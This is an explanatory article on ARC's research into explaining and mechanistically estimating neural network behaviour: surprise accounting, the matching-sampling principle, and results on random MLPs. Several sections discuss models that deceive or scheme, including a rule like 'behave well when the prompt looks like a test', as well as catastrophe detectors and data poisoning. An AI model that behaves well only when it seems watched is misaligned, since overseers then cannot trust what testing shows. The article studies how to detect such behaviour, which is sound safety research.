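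To handle the remaining case, tampering that no investigation would uncover, Christiano would like to refer to the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple version of this idea, searching for hidden structure in a model by looking for the reason behind correlations in its output. Christiano calls his account of why this should work "far from a complete story". Another reader pointed out that a mechanism labeled "diamond" might instead track pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who labeled the training data.

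### Where to spend the effort

Under the plan Matolcsi describes, the search for explanations gets a fixed share of the compute used for training. The search would explain the easiest and most important things first, and ARC would have to hope it reached every place where deception could be hidden before the compute ran out. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation.

Counting bits alone would be a bad way to allocate effort. If a model deceives people on one input in a million, someone who knows only this rate has about 21 bits of surprise left to explain across a million inputs. A fact about punctuation that removes 0.001 bits per input removes 1,000 bits over the same inputs (own calculation). A search guided by this count would therefore investigate many facts about punctuation before the deception.

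ARC considered directing the search with a catastrophe detector. A weaker but trusted model, given much more time to think, would judge whether each of the stronger model's actions was catastrophic. The search would then explain why the two models together so rarely output "catastrophic", which should lead it to the relevant parts of the stronger model. When Matolcsi left, ARC had no method for tracing the detector's output back to those parts. The explanation would also have to begin during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text and there is no particular task to explain.

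One defender of the plan replied that training already solves a similar problem. A model doesn't have enough parameters to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, but it does have to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". These trade-offs emerge as training lowers the loss, without anyone specifying which facts to compress. A suitable loss for explanations could copy these trade-offs, so that explanations would take a fact for granted only to the extent that training does. Deceptive behavior would not count as a basic fact, because a model that deceives intentionally has reasons for doing so.

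The skeptical response, apparently from Matolcsi, was that a preference for simplicity may be enough to explain why training works, but it doesn't rule out scheming, the deceptive pursuit of hidden goals. An explanation would have to cover scheming even where scheming neither improved the model's performance nor made anything simpler, yet leave out everything else irrelevant to performance.

The defense amounts to adopting the language implicit in training, in which a fact has a short description if gradient descent learns it easily. That language would suit the apples and the Moon, since the model learned them separately. It is less reassuring about good behavior. If training produced the simple rule "behave well when the prompt looks like a test", an explanation that included this rule would be very useful. But "behave well" is shorter and fits the same training data, so the loss must somehow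 favor the rule that is actually in the weights.

Another ARC researcher suggested that the immediate goal should be a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would involve brute facts about data. After talking with colleagues, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid such facts, because realistic models learn from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. In practice, the inputs would probably come from another model trained on real data, so the estimate would still involve brute facts.

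### ARC's 2026 reply

ARC gave a much more definite answer in a 2026 reply. Christiano almost certainly wrote it, since it mentions being back at ARC and draws the same distinction as *Returning to ARC*, in nearly the same words, between learning about the data and testing computational machinery.

When Matolcsi wrote his critique, ARC expected to treat some purely logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Christiano came to see this as dangerous, because anyone who accepts the queen's value without explanation has no clear reason to demand an explanation for "the model tells the truth".

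ARC now holds that an explanation can take facts for granted only if they describe data from an unknown source. The explanation has to account for everything that follows from computation alone. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program much less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC wants to predict the size of the effect from the program's workings, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. An explanation can take for granted that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the data, but it has to derive the model's good behavior, because that results from a computation on the data.

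In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer gives a reason for treating facts about the world differently from facts about the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for help with homework or relationships, so ARC has to measure it. Measuring it is safe because nothing has optimized facts about the world to fool people, whereas training has heavily optimized the model to look good to them.

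The reply also removes most of the allocation problem. ARC now hopes to learn a single explanation during training, about the same size as the model, that covers all of the model's structure. An estimator that becomes more accurate with more compute would handle the unstructured details. This fits the shift toward outperforming random sampling in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The search would no longer have to choose which behaviors to explain, although a very specific question might still need extra advice.

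An explanation sometimes has to be longer than the system it explains. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe. Explaining a correlation between cells, however, might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC hoped that in that case finding the pattern would take no more compute than running the simulation in which it appears.

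The data still needs some allocation. ARC would learn facts about the environment, such as "the calculator gives accurate results", with the same kinds of flexible models that machine learning already uses. Christiano thinks that learning everything needed to predict the AI's loss would capture at least everything the AI could have learned. The apples and the Moon could then remain separate facts, since the AI predicts them without a theory of gravity. But the learning could also capture more than that, so the search could still waste effort on facts that the AI doesn't know.

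Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with Christiano's update. The proposal is also untested. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, and Christiano plans to test the idea once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC's most ambitious goals include separating data from computation, and Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving them before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

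### How long is "the model is always nice"?

Christiano ends his reply by arguing that ARC doesn't need to separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't, because it can prefer simpler ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" corresponds to a tiny set of the model's parameters. "The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is, in his view, about as complicated as the whole model. The data could in principle come from someone who draws prompts at random and throws out any on which this particular model misbehaves, but no reasonable learner would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

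Some facts can't be explained by simpler ones. If someone picks a function at random and publishes a table of its values, the table is the best available description of the function. Winer discusses a measure called sophistication, which separates an object's structure from detail that can't be explained. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a typical member. A table of 256 random bits has no structure beyond being 256 random bits, and its values are brute facts. Like other measures based on program length, sophistication depends on the choice of universal machine.

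The claim about nice behavior is short in English and would also be short in most of the languages considered so far. Surprise accounting takes the network as given, so "this circuit always outputs TRUE" doesn't have to include a description of the circuit. Such a claim is long only if the language has no short way to refer to the network.

Suppose a model M misbehaves on 1% of the prompts that people might send but on none of the prompts in the data. Someone who expects the data to be a random selection of what people might send has log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145, bits of surprise per prompt. Stating that the data contain only prompts on which M behaves well removes this surprise. Whether this saves more bits than the statement adds depends on how the language refers to M.

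| How the language refers to M (own calculations) | Bits for the statement | Prompts needed to repay them |
|---|---|---|
| By a short name | 20 | 1,380 |
| By a program that trains M from scratch | 1 million | 69 million |
| By listing a trillion weights at 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion |

Suppose that all the prompts in the data look like tests, that M always behaves well on such prompts, and that stating the fact about the prompts takes 30 bits. Together with M's weights, this fact explains the good behavior and shows when it might end. The uninformative 20-bit statement has a lower total than this useful explanation if M has a short name, but a far higher total in the other two languages.

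The second row includes the training program because of an example from Winer. AlphaZero, a network that plays board games, has no training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine it completely, so a short program can describe it, although that program takes a very long time to run. Even a huge model can therefore be simple in a language without a time limit. Winer suggests that ARC could describe such a network with a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. A strict enough time limit would rule out repeating the training, and describing M might then take about as many bits as storing its weights.

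Christiano's argument therefore needs only a rough ordering of simplicity, but it also needs a language in which facts about the data can't refer to M by a short name. A rough ordering is enough because the gap between 30 bits and 16 trillion bits is so wide that a translator of a few hundred bits makes no difference. But the gap exists only under the restriction on naming M, which comes from separating data and computation, not from preferring simplicity. Without that restriction, an explanation with a trillion parameters would also have room for billions of small facts such as "M answers cooking questions nicely", which together could replace the one large fact.

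The restriction is harder to justify when the data depend on the model. If developers use a close relative of M to filter the training prompts, the hypothesis that Christiano dismisses is nearly true, and a language suited to the data would need a short name for a model very similar to M. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants data to corrupt a model, because such data may well be designed to fool people.

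Other AI systems are a more common difficulty. If M passes some of its work to another AI, "the helper does what it is told" is a fact about M's environment, just like the accuracy of a calculator. An explanation could assume this fact in a few bits, even though doing so explains the helper's behavior by its goals, which Matolcsi warned about. Christiano accepts that if one AI built another, people would remain uncertain about the new AI, and so would the AI that built it. ARC plans to give automated researchers the same alignment techniques as human researchers, with no guarantee that every later system will be aligned.

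## Replacing the sum of bits by accuracy for a given amount of compute

In its day-to-day work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now mostly avoids counting bits for statements. Instead, it gives an estimator a network, an explanation and limited compute, and checks how far the estimate is from the truth. An explanation is better if it leads to a smaller error for the same compute, however it is worded.

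### Squared error at a given budget

Suppose a network's true average output over random inputs is μ and an estimator gives m, so the squared error is (m − μ)². Random sampling provides a benchmark for any amount of compute. If a single output has variance V, averaging N sampled outputs takes N runs of the network and has an expected squared error of V/N. An estimator matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of compute.

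Error and compute are never added together, so nobody has to decide how many bits an operation is worth. Statements aren't assigned a number of bits either, so a long explanation is a disadvantage only because the estimator takes longer to read it. Hilton's Boolean circuit, whose true average output is 1 if TRUE counts as 1, illustrates the difference.

| Explanation (estimates and errors: own calculation) | Estimate | Squared error | Total bits, original language | Total bits, separate addresses |
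|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 107.25 | 111.2 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOTs | 0.78125 | 0.0479 | 107.17 | 242.5 |
| Full pattern | 1 | 0 | 23 | 205.4 |

Giving every gate and wire a separate address made the full pattern score worse than the final OR gate, but it doesn't change the squared errors. The assumptions about what the explanation leaves out still matter. For example, if we assume all 16 gate types are equally likely, the pattern of NOTs leaves the estimate at 0.75 and the error at 0.0625.

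A single network is a poor test of an estimator. For this circuit, sampling gets the exact answer after one run because every input gives TRUE, and an estimate for one network can also be close by luck. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants estimators to match sampling on average over many networks. The center prefers this measure because it is easier to work with and more relevant to estimating the probability of rare failures.

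The measure has no equivalent of "full understanding", for which ARC still uses surprise accounting. The 23-bit and 18.9-bit explanations of the circuit both have an error of 0, so the measure can distinguish them only by how long the estimator takes to use them. ARC generally considers it easier to match sampling than to reach full understanding.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling, given suitable explanations. The first version in ARC's *Competing with sampling* has three steps:

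1. For every architecture, there is an estimator.
2. For every setting of that architecture's weights, there is then an explanation whose length is at most a constant times the number of parameters.
3. For every tolerance ε, the estimator then takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error is at most ε² × V.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

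The estimator serves as the description language, since it determines which explanations are allowed and what each one means. It has to be fixed before anyone chooses the weights, so no one can add a convenient new word to the language after studying a particular network. The explanation has to be fixed before the tolerance, so the same explanation has to work for every time budget.

The length bound is loose enough to make many disputes about wording irrelevant. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights and 32,640 pairs of output neurons, so flagging which pairs are correlated takes about half a bit per weight. A clumsier language that took 20 times as many bits would still meet the bound with a larger constant. Flagging groups of three neurons in the same way would take 42 bits per weight, and no constant is large enough for all layers because this number grows with width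 (own calculation). A larger constant also can't cover the difference in length between parity formulas with and without XOR gates, because that difference grows with the number of inputs.

ARC wants the bound partly so that it can learn the explanation alongside the weights without slowing training down much. It also argues that an object with far more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

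### An explanation that states the answer

ARC itself points out a flaw in the first version. The explanation can simply contain the network's average output, which the estimator can then return. Fixing the estimator in advance doesn't prevent this, because an estimator that reads the number and returns it works for any network.

ARC fixes this by testing the explanation on many questions. The network receives a question c as well as a random input x. The explanation can depend on the weights but not on c, and the estimator has to predict the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c. Its squared error, averaged over c, can be at most ε² times the variance of the output over x, also averaged over c.

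A list of answers fails this test. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and its explanation can use 16,000 bits. The network outputs 1 on either 25% or 75% of inputs, depending on the question, with no pattern that helps predict which. A list can store each answer in 1 bit, so it covers 16,000 questions. For every other question, the best guess is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.0625. Estimating the answer from N sampled inputs gives a squared error of 0.1875/N.

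| Bits in the question (own calculations) | Possible questions | Share on the list | List's average squared error | Sampling runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 100% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 14 | 16,384 | 97.7% | 0.0015 | 128 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 24.4% | 0.0472 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.5% | 0.0615 | 4 |

The list works well when it can cover nearly all the questions, but it becomes almost useless if each question is a few bits longer. A cleverer code can improve on a plain list, but with 20-bit questions it can lower the average error by at most about 2% (own calculation). An explanation that states a rule has no such limit. If the answer is 75% whenever the first and seventh bits of the question agree, stating that rule covers all million questions.

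ARC requires accuracy only on average over questions, because a question could encode a difficult program. If accuracy were required on every question, the estimator would have to analyze the worst possible program without help from the explanation, which can't depend on the question.

### Finding the explanation

An explanation is of little use if no one can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle called "train and explain". Someone first fixes a training algorithm, and then an explaining algorithm that may take at most a constant times as long. A random seed determines the weights only after both algorithms are fixed. The explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can follow the training and record structure as it develops. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

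Cryptography gives a reason to watch a network's training as well as study its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* by Michael Winer, concludes that analyzing network weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case.

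The search for an explanation may take too much compute. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that computational phenomena have good explanations, but he also thinks it more likely than not that finding an explanation is much harder than finding the phenomenon.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose someone searches every possible setting of the weights for the network whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. The explanation can include the claim that the network is an extreme case, but there may be no short evidence for this. Requiring such evidence would mean giving the estimator more time, by a factor of the length of the weights. ARC likes that version less, partly because it would probably take too much compute.

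### The remaining choices

The principle depends mostly on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without that word, the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself meets the time and error limits. Winer's informal rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen, whether in the network's final output, in parts of the network, or in anything derived from those parts.

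Winer illustrates the rule with a question from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 20. Sampling divides 20 by 1,000 and estimates 0.02. A mechanistic estimator can presume that the values are unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The checked values then give no evidence about the others, which are still expected to average 0, so the estimator divides 20 by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000002.

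If the presumption is right, the true average probably has a magnitude of around 0.00003, while an estimate from sampling 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03 (own calculation). If it is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC expects some explanation could then reveal the missing structure. Winer writes that the values' independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

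The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, so banning randomness wouldn't capture the distinction. In this example, the two methods check the same numbers and differ only in what they divide by.

The boundary between the architecture and the weights is also a choice. An "architecture" could have most of a trained network built in and leave only a few numbers free, and its estimator could then contain stored facts about that network. ARC considers a special case that avoids this, in which the architecture is a universal Turing machine with a limit on running time. A single estimator for that machine would work for every other architecture, because rewriting a network as a program adds only a constant number of bits. As in the invariance theorem, this constant can be large compared with the size of a small network.

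The distribution of questions determines how much each mistake counts. Suppose one question in a million describes a situation in which the network always causes a catastrophe, and the estimator predicts that it never does. This mistake adds 0.000001 to the average squared error. If the average variance is 0.1, sampling with 1,000 runs has an average squared error of 0.0001, so the mistake equals only 1% of sampling's error (own calculation). An estimator could therefore match sampling and still be useless for the question people care about most. Asking about dangerous situations more often would help, but someone has to know which situations to include.

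The distribution of networks matters in the same way. For the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center suggests two tests. One adds noise to the trained weights and averages the error over the noisy copies. The other trains new networks from different random seeds, which takes more compute but is a better test. A method that relied on a quirk of the original network could do well on noisy copies that keep the quirk but badly on new networks without it.

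### Sophistication and time limits

An explanation only needs to convey structure, because the estimator can use its computing time on the rest. In ARC's example, only the first 10 of a circuit's 100 inputs matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 inputs. The explanation consists of the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and the estimator finds the 49% by checking the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it counts half of the rest as 1s. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples (own calculation).

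The sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks typical. It is meant to measure structure separately from chance, so it leaves out the random-looking bits needed to pick the object out of the set.

Hilton's circuit shows how sophistication differs from the explanation cost. There are 2⁴⁵ circuits of its shape, and 2²² of them have the full pattern. Describing the circuit therefore takes 45 bits without using the pattern, or 22 bits plus the length of a program that specifies the pattern. In surprise accounting, the explanation cost of the pattern is 45 − 22 = 23 bits, whereas sophistication is the length of the program.

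If that program takes 100 bits, using it makes the description of this circuit longer, so the shortest description is the plain list of 45 choices. A circuit of the same kind with 64 inputs takes 381 bits to list in full. The pattern fixes 191 of those bits, so the description with the program takes 290 bits, and the pattern counts as structure (own calculation). As the circuit grows, the program stays about the same length, but the explanation in surprise accounting takes more bits.

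Program length alone is a poor guide to structure that an estimator can use. A short program can reproduce AlphaZero by repeating its training, but an estimator with time for only 10,000 runs of the network can't run that program. A list of the weights is quick to read, but it contains no description of their structure.

Winer therefore proposes time-limited sophistication, which allows only programs that finish within a set number of steps. His suggested series of ever longer and faster programs for AlphaZero could still satisfy the loose length bound. If each program is twice as long as the one before, the whole series is less than twice as long as the last one (own calculation).

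Time limits don't remove the dependence on the language. Changing the machine can alter running times as well as program lengths, so a program that just meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another.

Trained weights are very atypical among all possible weights, but they might be typical of a more structured distribution. ARC hopes such descriptions could specify that distribution, so that an estimator that works for random networks might also work for a trained network. *Competing with sampling* outlines a version in which the explanation is a compressed form of the weights that the estimator can unpack quickly.

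The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the plan doesn't quite work in that form. A network might start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The output could have a simple structure that controls the network's behavior, even though the weights have no short description that is quick to unpack. An explanation would then need to compress that output rather than the weights.

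Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked and writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

### Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much more progress on problems without learned structure. In 2025, it found a method that competes with sampling for estimating how often a random direction in n dimensions lies within 90 degrees of every direction on a random list. The method goes through the list one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the answer so far. More compute allows polynomials of higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the method uses degree 2 to compete with 10,000 samples and degree 3 to compete with a million (own calculation). ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) presents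 this and related methods, which also apply to random logic formulas and to the permanents of random matrices.

The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights without running it on any input. The method, an extension of covariance propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants in turn. Cumulants are statistics that include means, covariances and correlations among three or more neurons.

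For networks of width n and fixed depth, the method provably reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the tolerance ε shrinks fast enough as n grows.

The constants matter at realistic sizes. At a width of 256 and with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed roughly 1,000 times less computation than sampling. With four layers, they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as the K-th power of the depth when the method tracks cumulants up to order K. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when K is 4 (own calculation).

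The measure doesn't assign bits to each statement, but it does assign an amount of compute to each operation, so the unit of compute also affects the comparison. These figures count arithmetic operations, leave out redundant ones that an optimized program could avoid, and assume the ordinary method of multiplying matrices. ARC's programs are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware.

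The method depended on choosing the right statistics to track. In an early form, the error didn't shrink as the networks got wider, because cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are much larger than the others. When Wu and colleagues handled these separately and added one summary number for odd values of K, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K. ARC says it discovered such details because it decided to measure itself against sampling. The benchmark can therefore help researchers choose a language, even though it doesn't score the language directly.

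The method has its largest advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

The explanation is empty in all of these solved problems. The weights are random, so there is no learned structure to describe, and the estimator's built-in assumptions are enough. These results support the idea that deduction can beat sampling, but they don't test whether a short explanation can convey the structure of a trained network, where the choice of language should matter most.

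### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on low-order cumulants being the most important. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so an explanation would have to identify them. ARC calls random networks the "base case" of its program, by analogy with proof by induction. The "inductive step" would update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

ARC's closest attempt is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights from that layer to the output. The explanation is a set of polynomial coefficients describing the network's function. When the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator must compete with, the coefficients fit within the length bound. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if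 the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for less extreme cases.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random network twice as wide, using gradient descent on their mechanistic estimate of the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

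The 432-parameter *AlgZoo* network remains an open challenge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger models in that collection. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network easily beat sampling, but it was done by hand, and ARC is looking for methods that scale as well as training does. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC still can't explain even the simplest trained networks in the sense it wants.

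In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entries may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both, and the ranking depends on accuracy under a shared compute budget. The organizers therefore don't have to decide which methods count as mechanistic.

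On November 12, 2026, Winer's overview was still the newest post on the Alignment Research Center's blog. Christiano expects that if the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
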